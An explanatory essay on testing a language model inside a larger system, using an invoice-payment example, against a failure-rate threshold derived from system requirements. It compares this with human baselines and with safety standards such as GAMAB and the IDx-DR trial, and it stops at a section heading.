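# Testing a Language Model's Reliability Inside a Larger System Without a Human Baseline

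## What it means to test a model against a threshold

Companies now build large language models into larger software systems. The model might sort incoming mail or extract figures from a document, while ordinary code does the rest. The operator usually has a requirement for the whole system, such as a maximum fraction of payments that may go wrong, and this limits how often the model may fail. The operator can test the model against that limit by running it on inputs like those it will receive in use, counting the failures, and working out what the count implies about its failure rate. The test doesn't require knowing how well people do the same task. The method comes from software reliability engineering, where engineers have spent decades estimating how often programs fail in use, and researchers have recently begun to adapt it to language models.

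### An invoice system and three questions about it

A company might use such a system to pay its suppliers. Invoices arrive as PDFs, scans and occasionally photographs. A language model reads each one and outputs the amount due and the supplier's bank account number. A rule-based check, written in plain code, compares both with the purchase order, which is the company's record of what it ordered, from whom and at what price. The system pays the invoice if they match and otherwise holds it for a clerk. The check catches some errors but misses others. It has to tolerate small differences in the amount, because freight and rounding mean that invoices rarely match the order to the cent, and some older orders have no account number to compare with.

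The finance manager who has to approve the model could ask whether it is better than another model, as good as the clerks, or good enough for the job. These questions are easy to confuse, and evidence that answers one may be irrelevant to the others.

Leaderboards help buyers choose between models. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on 160 bookkeeping and month-end tasks and scored each model by the share of expert-written grading criteria that its answers met. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 56.4%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came second with 52.6%. These scores don't establish whether any of the models, from Fable 5 down to the last-place model at 24.4%, is good enough to read invoices. The tasks were much harder than reading two fields (each needed seven or eight files on average), and a ranking doesn't show what score a particular job requires.

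Comparing a model with people requires measuring how people perform. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for judging how close AI systems are to human-level ability, proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is sensible for the framework's purpose, but for the payment system it would be expensive and unnecessary, because the number of wrong payments the company can tolerate doesn't depend on whether adults misread account numbers more often than the model does.

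Engineers call checking whether the model is good enough for the job "validation". NIST, the US standards institute, follows the ISO 9000 standard in defining it as confirming, with objective evidence, that a thing meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The requirements come from the use, so the definition doesn't mention comparing the model with another model or a person.

### Component, demand, failure rate, threshold

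The *component* is the part of the system made up of the language model and its prompt, settings and output format. A *demand* is one occasion on which the system uses the component, here to read one invoice. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that the component fails on a demand drawn from actual use. For now, it fails if it gets the amount or the account number wrong. The *system target*, T, is the highest acceptable probability that the whole system fails on a demand, here by making a wrong payment. The *component threshold*, p\*, is the highest failure rate at which the system still meets T. It depends on T and on how many of the model's errors the check misses.

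The words "drawn from actual use" carry more weight than they seem to. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs that the component receives in use, and p has no value until someone specifies it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the textbook formula for a program that always returns the same output for the same input. A language model may not, so the version for a language model has a probability in place of a yes or no:

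p = Σ π(x) · q(x)

Here π(x) is the share of demands of kind x, q(x) is the probability that the component fails on that kind, and the sum runs over all kinds.

Suppose the model misreads one typed PDF in a thousand and one photographed invoice in twenty. A company whose suppliers send 98% PDFs and 2% photographs has p = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.2%. A company that receives 30% photographs has p of about 1.6%, about eight times as high, with the same model and prompt. If both set a threshold of 1%, the first company should accept the component and the second should reject it.

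A list of the model's known weaknesses would not have shown this, since the list is the same for both companies. Zhao illustrates the point with an old study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

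### Reliability, accuracy, capability and safety

The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability that software operates without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) restate this for language models as the probability of completing a specified number of future tasks without failure, under a given operational profile. Counting tasks instead of hours suits a component that runs only when called. They restrict the definition to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory of earlier tasks would make the outcomes depend on one another. An invoice reader that starts a new session for each document meets this condition.

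If the demands are independent and p stays constant, the probability of n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.2% and 500 invoices a month, this is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the company should expect at least one misread invoice in nearly two months out of three. The threshold test concerns p itself, and anyone who knows p can compute this probability for any period.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and design their metrics to be independent of how often the agent succeeds. One of their consistency measures scores each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of repeated runs that succeed. A model that misreads the same invoice on every run has s = 0 and gets the maximum score of 1. They chose this deliberately because,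 they argue, average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. That distinction is useful to someone repairing an invoice reader, but it does not affect whether the model meets the threshold, which applies to p, and p is the same in both cases.

Benchmark accuracy is the figure that people most often mistake for reliability. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old Google model by now, extract the fields of Spanish electricity invoices. Their best prompt reached an F1 score of 97.61%. (F1 combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of the values on the page that the model found.) It is tempting to read this as a failure rate of 2.4%, and for the payment system that would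 be wrong in at least two ways:

- The score averages over all the fields on an invoice, more than fifty on every layout, and a payment needs two. Among the fields that gave the model most trouble were the website and the customer-service phone number, which a payment system can ignore. On the other hand, a wrong account number hardly moves an average over fifty fields, while for the payment system it is a complete failure.
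- The score comes from synthetic invoices in just three layouts, a mix that would match a real company's post only by accident. Layout mattered a good deal: when the researchers tried a prompt without worked examples on all six of their layouts, precision (the share of extracted values that are right) ran from 86.91% on the easiest layout to 77.67% on the hardest.

The model's failure rate in the payment system could therefore lie well below 2.4% or well above it.

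Capability is what a model can do at all. If the invoice reader gets a smudged scan right on one attempt in four, it is capable of reading the scan, but the system pays the invoice based on a single attempt. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two cases in which a model attempts each of ten tasks four times. In the first, it solves nine tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth. In the second, it solves nine of the ten tasks at least once, but none on all four attempts. The best-case score is 90% in both cases, but the share of tasks solved on every attempt falls from 90% to zero.

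The gap between capability and consistency also appears in real accounting work. Benchek and colleagues ran every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 solved the most tasks at least once (21.5%), but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most tasks all eight times (2.6%), so a buyer choosing on capability would have picked a different model from one choosing on consistency. I would not apply either percentage to invoice reading, which is far easier.

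Safety concerns harm. If the model garbles the account number on one scan in ten and the check holds every such invoice, the component is unreliable, but no money goes to the wrong account and the clerks just have more work. If it fails once in 50,000 invoices and that failure sends a large sum irrecoverably to a stranger, the component is reliable but the system may still be unsafe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe both cases in general terms, and add that assessing reliability and assessing safety require the same statistics when every failure is catastrophic. Otherwise, a low p can support a safety argument, but someone still has to analyse the hazards. Zhao leaves security against deliberate attacks, such as forged invoices, to a separate threat analysis.

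### Human baselines and reference labels

To count failures, the tester needs to know the right answers, which often come from people. This is probably why so many evaluations seem to need a human comparison when they don't. A *reference label* is the answer the tester counts as correct when scoring an output. A *human baseline* is people's measured performance on the same task, used as the standard of comparison. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate panel of people for each. An evaluation panel supplies the labels used to score the classifier, and a benchmark panel supplies the labels whose performance is compared with the classifier's.

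*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 50 law firm invoices, some real and some synthetic, asking whether the client should approve or dispute each one. Nine experienced reviewers set the correct answers, and a separate group of lawyers and finance staff did the same task as the models. The best model agreed with the correct answers 92% of the time, compared with 72% for experienced lawyers. The sample is small and the researchers work for Onit, which has a commercial interest in the field, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution.

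The 92% depends on the Ground Truth Team but not on the Human Invoice Review Team, so a company could compare the model's 8% error rate with its own threshold even without the reviewers' results. A company that could tolerate only a 1% error rate would have to reject the model on these figures, however much it outperformed the lawyers.

In the payment system, a clerk might type out the correct amount and account number for a few thousand test invoices. Those labels need to be right, and the company can improve them by having a second clerk repeat the work or by asking the supplier. The clerk's error rate in everyday work is not part of the calculation. When the truth is available from another source, Resnick and colleagues advise scoring against it directly instead of using human labels as a stand-in. Their examples include fraud investigations that later confirm or refute a first classification.

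Bad labels do distort the result. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found label errors throughout popular benchmarks, enough to hide failures that the models were still making. After cleaning up examples from fifteen benchmarks, they found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems. But a wrong label is a fault in the test, so the solution is to correct the label, and measuring how well people do the task would not help.

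Evaluators of AI agents make the same distinction. The annotators in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) labelled records of agents at work without seeing any automated evaluator's verdict, so that their labels could serve as an independent reference. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), by contrast, two people attempted each task themselves, and the benchmark explicitly treats their attempts as points of comparison, not as reference answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, lets a developer leave out a human baseline and explain instead why one would be infeasible or uninformative.

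### The test in one line

Accept the component if the evidence shows that p is at or below p\*.

If the threshold is 1% and the model fails on 0.9% of the test invoices, the company has not shown that the model meets the threshold, because the true failure rate could easily be above 1%. The upper confidence bound on the failure rate has to be below the threshold, and the observed share of failures is only one of the inputs used to calculate that bound. Zhao's example of an acceptance rule, for a customer-support model, takes this form. It requires the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure to be below a hypothetical 2.5%.

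To get that far, the company has to do the following:

1. Derive p\* from the system target T.
2. Write down what counts as a failure, and obtain reference labels to score against.
3. Fix the *configuration*, meaning the exact model version, prompt, settings, tools and data sources, and draw the test inputs from the operational profile.
4. Run enough trials for the bound to be able to clear p\*, and compare the two.
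5. Check that the result carries over to the whole system, for instance that the purchase-order check catches as many of the model's errors as the derivation of p\* assumed.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly say that a reliability claim needs a failure definition, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They also require evidence from the exact configuration that goes into use. If the company later rewrites the prompt or moves to a newer model, it has to retest whatever the change affects, because the old p may no longer describe the component it is running.

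## When human performance is the right standard and when it is not

The finance manager who has to approve the invoice reader can ignore the clerks' error rate if the following argument holds:

1. She has to decide whether to accept or reject the component.
2. The threshold p\* follows from what the system needs, which is to keep wrong payments at or below T.
3. The tester can decide whether each output is a failure without comparing the component with people.
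4. The clerks' error rate therefore can't change the decision.

Suppose p\* is 1% and the tests put the upper confidence bound on the model's failure rate at 0.6%. The manager accepts the component. Learning later that the clerks misread 3% of invoices, or only 0.1%, might change how good she thinks the model is, but the payment system meets its target either way. Measuring the clerks would have cost money without changing her decision.

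The fourth statement does follow from the other three. Those three are assumptions about the situation, though, and each of them is sometimes false.

### Hard cases for the argument

Accepting or rejecting the component is often only part of the decision. Suppose p\* is still 1%, tests put the model's failure rate between 1.3% and 1.7%, and the clerks, whom nobody has measured, misread 2% of invoices. The manager rejects the model, and the invoices go back to clerks who misread more of them. The model doesn't meet the requirement, but neither do the clerks (assuming the check catches their errors no better than the model's), and testing only the model can't reveal that. To decide who should read the invoices while the company improves the model or strengthens the check, the manager needs the clerks' error rate.

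A company deciding whether to replace its clerks with a model also needs a human baseline. Suppose clerks cost $2.00 per invoice and, with the check behind them, cause one wrong payment in 2,000 invoices, while the model costs $0.10 and causes one in 500. If the threshold T is 0.25%, both meet it, so the threshold test doesn't show which is better. If the average wrong payment costs $400, the total cost per invoice is $2.20 with the clerks and $0.90 with the model. If it costs $2,000, the totals are $3.00 and $4.10. The model is cheaper only if the average wrong payment costs less than about $1,270, a figure the company can't calculate without measuring the clerks' cost and error rate.

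The argument also assumes that someone can specify what the system needs. A developer testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon usually has no equivalent of T. If the model scores 60% on a benchmark of laboratory knowledge, the developer can't tell from the score alone how dangerous the model is, and comparing it with experts' scores is one of the few ways to interpret it.

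In spring 2025, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six benchmarks with those of earlier Gemini models. This showed that the model had improved, but not whether the improvement mattered. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added the scores of human experts, which made the comparison far more useful for judging the risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three benchmarks and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

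They also point out a flaw in one of these comparisons. A human baseline helps only if people and the model take the same test, but on the virology benchmark the experts had to pick every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. Scores can differ a lot between the two formats. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one option and 44% when it had to pick them all, on slightly different sets of questions.

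Finally, the tester may not be able to define failure without referring to people. This problem doesn't arise for the invoice reader, because the amount due and the account number have right answers. A model that drafts replies to suppliers' complaints is harder to score. If the company defines a failure as a reply worse than a competent clerk would have written, the tester will have to collect clerks' replies for comparison. The company can usually avoid this by listing what makes a reply unacceptable, such as a false statement about the supplier's account or a promise the company can't keep. People may still judge whether a reply breaks one of these rules, but their judgments are then reference labels rather than a human baseline.

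Sometimes nobody knows whether a test item can be solved. Suppose a supplier photographs an invoice with a coffee stain over the total, and the model guesses the amount wrongly. The tester knows the right amount because the supplier confirmed it. This counts as a failure when estimating p, even if no human could have read the photograph, because the company may still pay the wrong amount.

But to know whether a better model would help, the tester has to find out whether the information is in the photograph. If a clerk can read it, the information is there. If several clerks can't, that is weaker evidence that it is missing, since a model might pick up something they missed. The tester needs clerks only for the items the model got wrong, which costs much less than measuring the clerks' error rate on a representative sample. If, for example, 0.8% of invoices are truly illegible and p\* is 0.5%,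 no model that has to answer every time can pass, and the company needs a way to send those invoices to a clerk.

### Requirements that are themselves comparisons

Sometimes the requirement refers directly to an existing system or to people. A company might promise its auditors that automation won't cause more wrong payments than the clerks did. T is then the rate of wrong payments under the clerks, and somebody has to measure it.

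French law similarly requires a new technical system on a railway to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Engineers call this principle GAMAB, after its French initials, or GALE ("globally at least equivalent") in English. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares it with the US rule that the maker of a new medical device must show it to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes GAMAB more strictly, as requiring the new system to exceed the old one, but the French phrase means "at least as good".

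For automated cars, the existing system is a human driver. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes a criterion called positive risk balance, which requires an automated driving system to perform statistically better than human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that two sets of rules for such systems, UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426, both use human driving performance as the baseline for acceptable risk. A manufacturer subject to such a rule has to compare its system with human drivers, even if it can estimate the system's crash rate well.

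A comparison with human drivers also has to specify the driving conditions. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* criticises the UN regulation because, unlike the EU regulation, it does not tie its acceptance criteria to the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. A car that drives itself only on motorways in good weather should be compared with people driving in those conditions.

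Regulation 402/2013 on railway risk assessment (European Union, 2013) sets stricter conditions for what can serve as a reference. The existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use, have similar functions and interfaces, and run in similar operational and environmental conditions. By this standard, the invoice company couldn't use a published error rate for data-entry staff in another industry. It would need figures for clerks who read the same suppliers' invoices and whose entries go through the same purchase-order check.

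The word "globally" in GAMAB means that the comparison applies to the whole system, so a component can be worse than the person it replaces. Suppose the clerks misread 0.5% of invoices and the check misses 40% of their errors, which gives wrong payments on 0.2% of invoices. Suppose also that the model misreads 1%, twice as many, but its errors are cruder, so the check misses only 15% of them. Wrong payments then fall to 0.15% of invoices, which makes the new system safer than the old one.

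The company in this example needs the clerks' figures to set T at 0.2%. Once it has T, it can derive a threshold for the model in the usual way (here about 1.3%) and test the model against it. If the company instead required the model to match the clerks' 0.5%, it would reject a component that makes the system safer.

Testing a claim of human-level ability requires a human baseline, because the claim compares the component itself with people. If a vendor advertises that its model reads invoices as accurately as an experienced clerk, a buyer can check the claim only by measuring experienced clerks on the same invoices. A buyer who only wants to run the payment system doesn't need to know whether the claim is true.

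### Limits that don't depend on a comparison

Railway engineers don't have to compare every new system with an old one. Under the European Union regulation, the organisation proposing a change can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The independent body that assesses the proposal can't require any particular method. In *Is it safe enough?*, van Veen (2014) uses a train's brakes as an example of following a code, since they are acceptable if they achieve the deceleration that the rules prescribe. The example of comparison is station platforms, which builders have made in much the same way for more than 170 years.

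The organisation has to use explicit estimation for hazards that the other two methods don't cover, and compare its estimate with a limit from legislation. According to van Veen, the limit when he wrote was 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for functional failures that could plausibly lead directly to a catastrophe. At or below this rate, the risk didn't have to be reduced further. An engineer can check a braking controller against this limit without knowing how often train drivers brake too late.

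Under the current annex, the designer may work to a less demanding target if a failure doesn't lead directly to an accident and other barriers keep the system just as safe. In the invoice system, the purchase-order check is such a barrier, which is why p\* can be higher than T.

Another absolute limit, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), is based on how often people die of natural causes, not on how well they drive trains or read signals. As Dong and colleagues explain it, a new system must not significantly increase the risk to the part of the population with the lowest natural death rate.

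| Principle | The new system is acceptable if | Human baseline? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAMAB or GALE | it is at least as safe as comparable existing systems | Only if people do the work in the existing system |
| Substantial equivalence | it is equivalent to a device already on the market | Only if the reference is a person's performance, which for devices it normally isn't |
| Positive risk balance | it performs statistically better than human drivers | Yes |
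| MEM | it adds no significant risk for the group with the lowest natural death rate | No |
| Explicit risk estimation | the estimated risk meets a stated criterion | No, unless the criterion refers to people |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | reducing the risk further would take unreasonable cost or effort | No |

Absolute limits also have weaknesses. Van Veen notes that organisations often judge risks with a matrix of severity and probability whose values they choose themselves, so one organisation can find a risk unacceptable while another only considers reducing it. He also warns that risk estimates for a completely new system will rest largely on educated guesses and may leave out hazards nobody imagined.

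This second problem is a good reason to study the clerks even when the decision doesn't depend on their error rate. Years of payment records could show that suppliers sometimes change banks in the middle of an order, or that two suppliers have nearly identical names. The company can add such cases to its list of hazards without calculating how often the clerks were wrong.

### An eye-disease classifier tested against preset goals

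The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI system, IDx-DR, in 2018, after a trial that used preset goals and no human baseline. IDx-DR is an image classifier, not a language model. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a common cause of blindness.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The researchers locked the software before the trial began, and the clinics' existing staff operated it after a short training course. The researchers had discussed two goals with the FDA in advance. The software had to detect more than 85% of the people who had more than mild disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those who didn't (specificity).

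The reference labels came from a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, whose graders had better evidence than the software, including wider stereoscopic photographs and scans of the retina's layers. The researchers could fully analyse the results of 819 participants. The software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, so the software met both goals.

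The trial didn't have ophthalmologists examine the same patients for comparison. Abràmoff and colleagues mention in their discussion earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on average, but whether the software passed didn't depend on those figures. The preset goal was higher than all three. If the researchers had only required the software to match the highest, a classifier that missed a quarter of all cases would have passed.

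The goals reflect what happens after the test. An eye specialist examines everyone the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit but not directly to unnecessary treatment. Missed cases don't get this second check, so the researchers call sensitivity a patient safety criterion.

The software's true sensitivity could still be below the 85% goal, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The software would have failed under a rule that required the whole interval to be above 85%. The interval for specificity, 88.3% to 92.7%, was entirely above its goal.

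The trial must have used a lower limit for its formal statistical test. Abràmoff and colleagues report that under worst-case assumptions for 40 people without complete reference grades, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which would still have ruled out their prespecified inferiority hypotheses. Anyone copying this design should state both the figure the estimate has to reach and the figure the confidence bound has to exceed, because they can differ by several percentage points.

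The FDA placed IDx-DR in class II, its middle category of device risk, and listed clinical performance testing among the safeguards against false positives. According to Innolitics' *K213037*, an entry in a third-party database of FDA decisions, the agency cleared version 2.3 in June 2022 as substantially equivalent to version 2.0. The evidence was the new version's performance on reused data from the original trial, where it had a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%. IDx-DR has thus met both an absolute standard and one based on comparison with older software.

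### What rules and reporting standards ask for

The EU's AI Act takes the same approach as the 2018 trial. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 9(8) will require testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". The article doesn't mention human performance or set any numbers, so a provider could still base a threshold on how often people fail, if that suited the purpose. Paying supplier invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but a company that fixed its metric and threshold before testing would be working in the way the article describes.

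*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, allows a developer to justify leaving out a human baseline on grounds of cost, legal restrictions or danger to participants. The developer can also argue that human scores would provide little information, because the tasks are trivial for people or because weaker models already far outperform experts. For full credit, the developer has to support the explanation with details, such as an estimate of what the study would have cost.

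The developer must also give readers some other way to interpret the score. One option is to ask experts which scores would be worrying. *STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates this with an invented panel of eight biosecurity specialists, who agree after three rounds of consultation that a score of 45–65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. A developer whose model isn't at the frontier can instead compare it with a stronger model, but the standard warns that this can hide a gradual rise in danger if each new model only has to look safe next to the one before.

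The same thing could happen at the invoice company. If it approves each new model for being no worse than the last, and each test is too small to detect a slight decline, the failure rate could rise above p\* over several upgrades. Testing every model against the same p\* prevents this. The threshold also gives the company the alternative reference point that the standard calls for, and the company can explain the missing human baseline by showing that the clerks' error rate wouldn't change the decision.

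### Thresholds that began as human error rates

The most serious objection to this approach is that many supposedly absolute thresholds are based on past human error rates. A manager who asks for at most 0.2% wrong payments may have chosen that figure because it has always been roughly the accounts department's error rate. The company would then be using a human baseline without admitting it, and perhaps without having measured it properly.

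There is good evidence that safety limits are often based on existing performance. When the European Union introduced common safety targets for railways, it based the first set on the railways' existing targets and performance, so that safety wouldn't decline in any member state. The EU also has harmonised design targets for technical systems, but a country may ask for a stricter target to preserve its existing level of safety, and a designer may use a looser one after showing that the existing level will be maintained. Dong and colleagues, who break system targets down into requirements for machine-learning components much as this method does, consider average human performance a promising starting point for setting the targets of many such systems. They cite proposals that self-driving cars should be as safe as human drivers, or a hundred times safer.

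In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) derive requirements from human performance. They argue that a vision component that takes over a human task should at least cope with image changes that don't affect human judgement. They showed about 2,000 participants pictures altered in eight ways, for instance with frost, blur or noise, and used the answers to estimate how much of each change people could tolerate, on a scale from 0 (no harmful visible change) to 1. The limit for frost was 0.84, so the component is required to stay as accurate when frost is added up to that level.

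Once they had the limits, Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers automatically. Software altered images within those limits and compared each classifier's accuracy on the altered images with its accuracy on the originals. The human study had already set the requirement, so nobody had to recruit new participants for each classifier. Engineers can reuse the requirement for any number of components.

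The main reply to the objection is that even if a threshold came from measuring people, the tester can check a component against it without measuring them again. If the invoice company based its T of 0.2% on a careful study of its clerks, it can test this year's model and next year's without repeating the study.

Unlike a comparison with people, a fixed threshold also stays the same when human performance changes. Suppose staff cuts double the clerks' rate of wrong payments to 0.4%. If the requirement is "no worse than the clerks", the model can now pass with twice the error rate. A fixed limit of 0.2% would change only if the company decided to tolerate more wrong payments.

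The human data in Hu and colleagues' study determine which altered images the component has to handle, not how often it may fail. The component has to match only its own accuracy on the original images. A classifier that recognises 70% of clear pictures and 70% of frosted ones meets the requirement, but whether 70% is good enough depends on the system around it. The invoice company could use the same method to find out how blurred a photograph can be before clerks start to misread it, and then ask suppliers for photographs at least that sharp. But if suppliers keep sending worse ones and the system keeps processing them, the resulting errors still count towards p.

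Some thresholds depend on how much money a company can afford to lose, and can be set without measuring human performance. If the company pays 6,000 invoices a year, loses $1,500 on an average wrong payment and can afford to lose $15,000 a year, it can tolerate ten wrong payments a year, or about 0.17% of invoices.

The objection does succeed when someone has copied a human error rate without checking it. A manager who sets T at 0.2% "because that's what the clerks get wrong" may never have measured the clerks, or may be relying on figures from years when nearly all invoices were typed and easy to read. The company would then be testing the model against a guess, however careful the test. Before it derives p\*, it needs to either measure the clerks once, on the invoices it receives now, or work out T from the losses it can afford.

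## Turning a system requirement into a threshold for the model

The calculation starts from T, the highest rate of wrong payments the company can tolerate. If the company can afford to lose $9,000 a year on wrong payments that average $1,500 each, it can tolerate six among its 6,000 invoices, so T is 6/6,000, or 0.1%.

Safety engineers do the same division for equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, they calculate the required probability of failure from how often the equipment is needed and how often they can tolerate the hazard. If the valve is needed once in ten years and engineers can tolerate a failed shutdown once in 10,000 years, the valve must fail on no more than one demand in a thousand.

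The purchase-order check allows p\* to be higher than T, but the model doesn't cause every wrong payment, and those with other causes use up part of the allowance. To combine the two effects, the company has to know how a misread invoice leads to a wrong payment.

### From hazards to a fault tree

Engineers often look for hazards with a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry. A team of specialists goes through the system and asks how each part could deviate from what the designers intended. Guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too late" help them think of more than the obvious failures. For the data that passes from the model to the check, a HAZOP might produce the following:

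| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong amount | The model reads the subtotal instead of the total | Wrong payment, if the difference is within the check's tolerance |
| Wrong account number | The model misreads a digit | Payment to a stranger, if the order has no account number to compare |
| No value | The model's output is in the wrong format | The system holds the invoice for a clerk |
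| Value too late | The model's server is overloaded | Late payment |

The team then draws a fault tree for each serious consequence. The consequence goes at the top, and its causes branch out below it, joined by AND gates (all the causes have to occur) or OR gates (any one is enough). A wrong payment happens if either of these is true:

- the model misreads the invoice AND the check lets the error through;
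- the model reads the invoice correctly AND something else goes wrong, for instance because the supplier sent the same invoice twice.

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate often leads to mistakes. The company needs the check's miss rate on invoices that the model has misread, which may differ from its miss rate on errors in general. Suppose the orders without an account number mostly belong to small suppliers who send photographs. The check is then weakest on the invoices that the model misreads most often, and a miss rate measured on randomly inserted errors would be too low.

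Dong and colleagues used this approach for a small underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and similar equipment, which they tested in a simulated water tank. Its machine-learning component was an image detector that had to recognise six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. The researchers first listed what the vehicle had to do, such as finding every asset it was meant to inspect, keeping a safe distance from each one and docking.

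Part of their HAZOP covered the data passing from the detector to the vehicle's path-planning software. If the detector misclassifies an object, the vehicle may steer erratically, come too close to an asset or hit it. The mitigations they listed included acoustic guidance, keeping the maximum safe distance when uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the detector on critical objects. They then linked the misclassification to its consequences in a chain of events, which became one branch of a fault tree with "loss of a safe distance to assets" at the top.

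An engineer can use such a tree to calculate the probability of the top event or to divide an allowed probability among the components. Dong and colleagues recommend trying different divisions until each component has a share it can achieve. This may take several rounds of retraining the model or improving other parts of the vehicle.

However, their safety argument gives the detector's threshold only as a symbol, P_req. They wanted to base the vehicle's safety target on how well human divers and remote operators do the same inspections, but noted that data on this are lacking. They estimated how often the detector misclassifies an object, but without a value for P_req, the estimate can't show whether the detector is reliable enough.

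### The formula for p\*

The invoice company has a T, so it can finish the calculation. It needs two more probabilities:

- a is the probability that the system fails when the component fails. In a simple chain like this one, a is the miss rate of the check.
- b is the probability that the system fails when the component doesn't.

The component fails on a share p of demands and works on the other 1 − p, so

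P(system failure) = p·a + (1 − p)·b

The system meets its target if this is at most T. Rearranging gives p·(a − b) ≤ T − b, and if a is larger than b, the highest acceptable value of p is

p\* = (T − b)/(a − b)

Suppose the check misses 10% of the model's errors, and one payment in 10,000 goes wrong even though the model read the invoice correctly. With T = 0.1%, a = 10% and b = 0.01%,

p\* = (0.001 − 0.0001)/(0.1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.9%

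At this rate, the model misreads about 54 of the year's 6,000 invoices. The check catches all but about five of these errors, and other causes add a little over half a wrong payment, for a total of six wrong payments.

When b is much smaller than a, p\* is roughly (T − b)/a, so doubling the miss rate halves the threshold:

| Miss rate of the check (a) | Threshold for the model (p\*) |
| --- | --- |
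| 1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.90% |
| 20% | 0.45% |
| 100% (no check) | 0.09% |

The table also shows which improvements are worth making. If the company cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5% by adding the missing account numbers to its old orders, the model can fail twice as often. If it instead eliminates every wrong payment not caused by the model, p\* only rises from 0.9% to 1.0%.

The company has to estimate a and b. Both estimates can be wrong, and they can shift when the company changes the model. To measure a, it can run real model errors through the check and count how many get past. If 20 out of 200 do, the best estimate is 10%, but the true miss rate could plausibly be 15%. A cautious company would use 15%, which would lower p\* to 0.6%.

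An error in b matters less as long as b is far below T. If b were 0.02% instead of 0.01%, p\* would still be 0.8%. If b were 0.05%, p\* would be only 0.5%.

### When the formula gives a strange answer

If T is below b, p\* is negative. The system would then miss its target even with a model that never failed, because the other causes alone produce too many wrong payments. The company has to reduce b, for instance by adding a check for duplicate invoices, or accept a higher T. If T equals b, the system meets its target only with a model that never fails.

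If T is at least as high as a, p\* is 100% or more, so any model would pass. The check is then strong enough to protect the system even from a model that gets every invoice wrong.

A model that got every invoice wrong would be useless, since the clerks would have to process nearly all of them. The formula still allows such a model because T only limits wrong payments. In the extreme case where the check catches every model error, a is zero, and the system makes fewer wrong payments with a bad model than with a good one because it pays hardly any invoices.

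To prevent this, the company can set a second target for held invoices and use the same formula. Suppose the clerks can handle 5% of invoices, and the system holds 3% of those the model reads correctly because the supplier charged more than the agreed price. When the model fails, the system holds 90% of the invoices. The threshold is then (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.9 − 0.03), or 2.3%. The limit on wrong payments is stricter, so the model's threshold remains 0.9%. If the clerks could only handle 3.5% of invoices, the target for held invoices would set the threshold, at about 0.6%.

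### Separate thresholds for errors that do different harm

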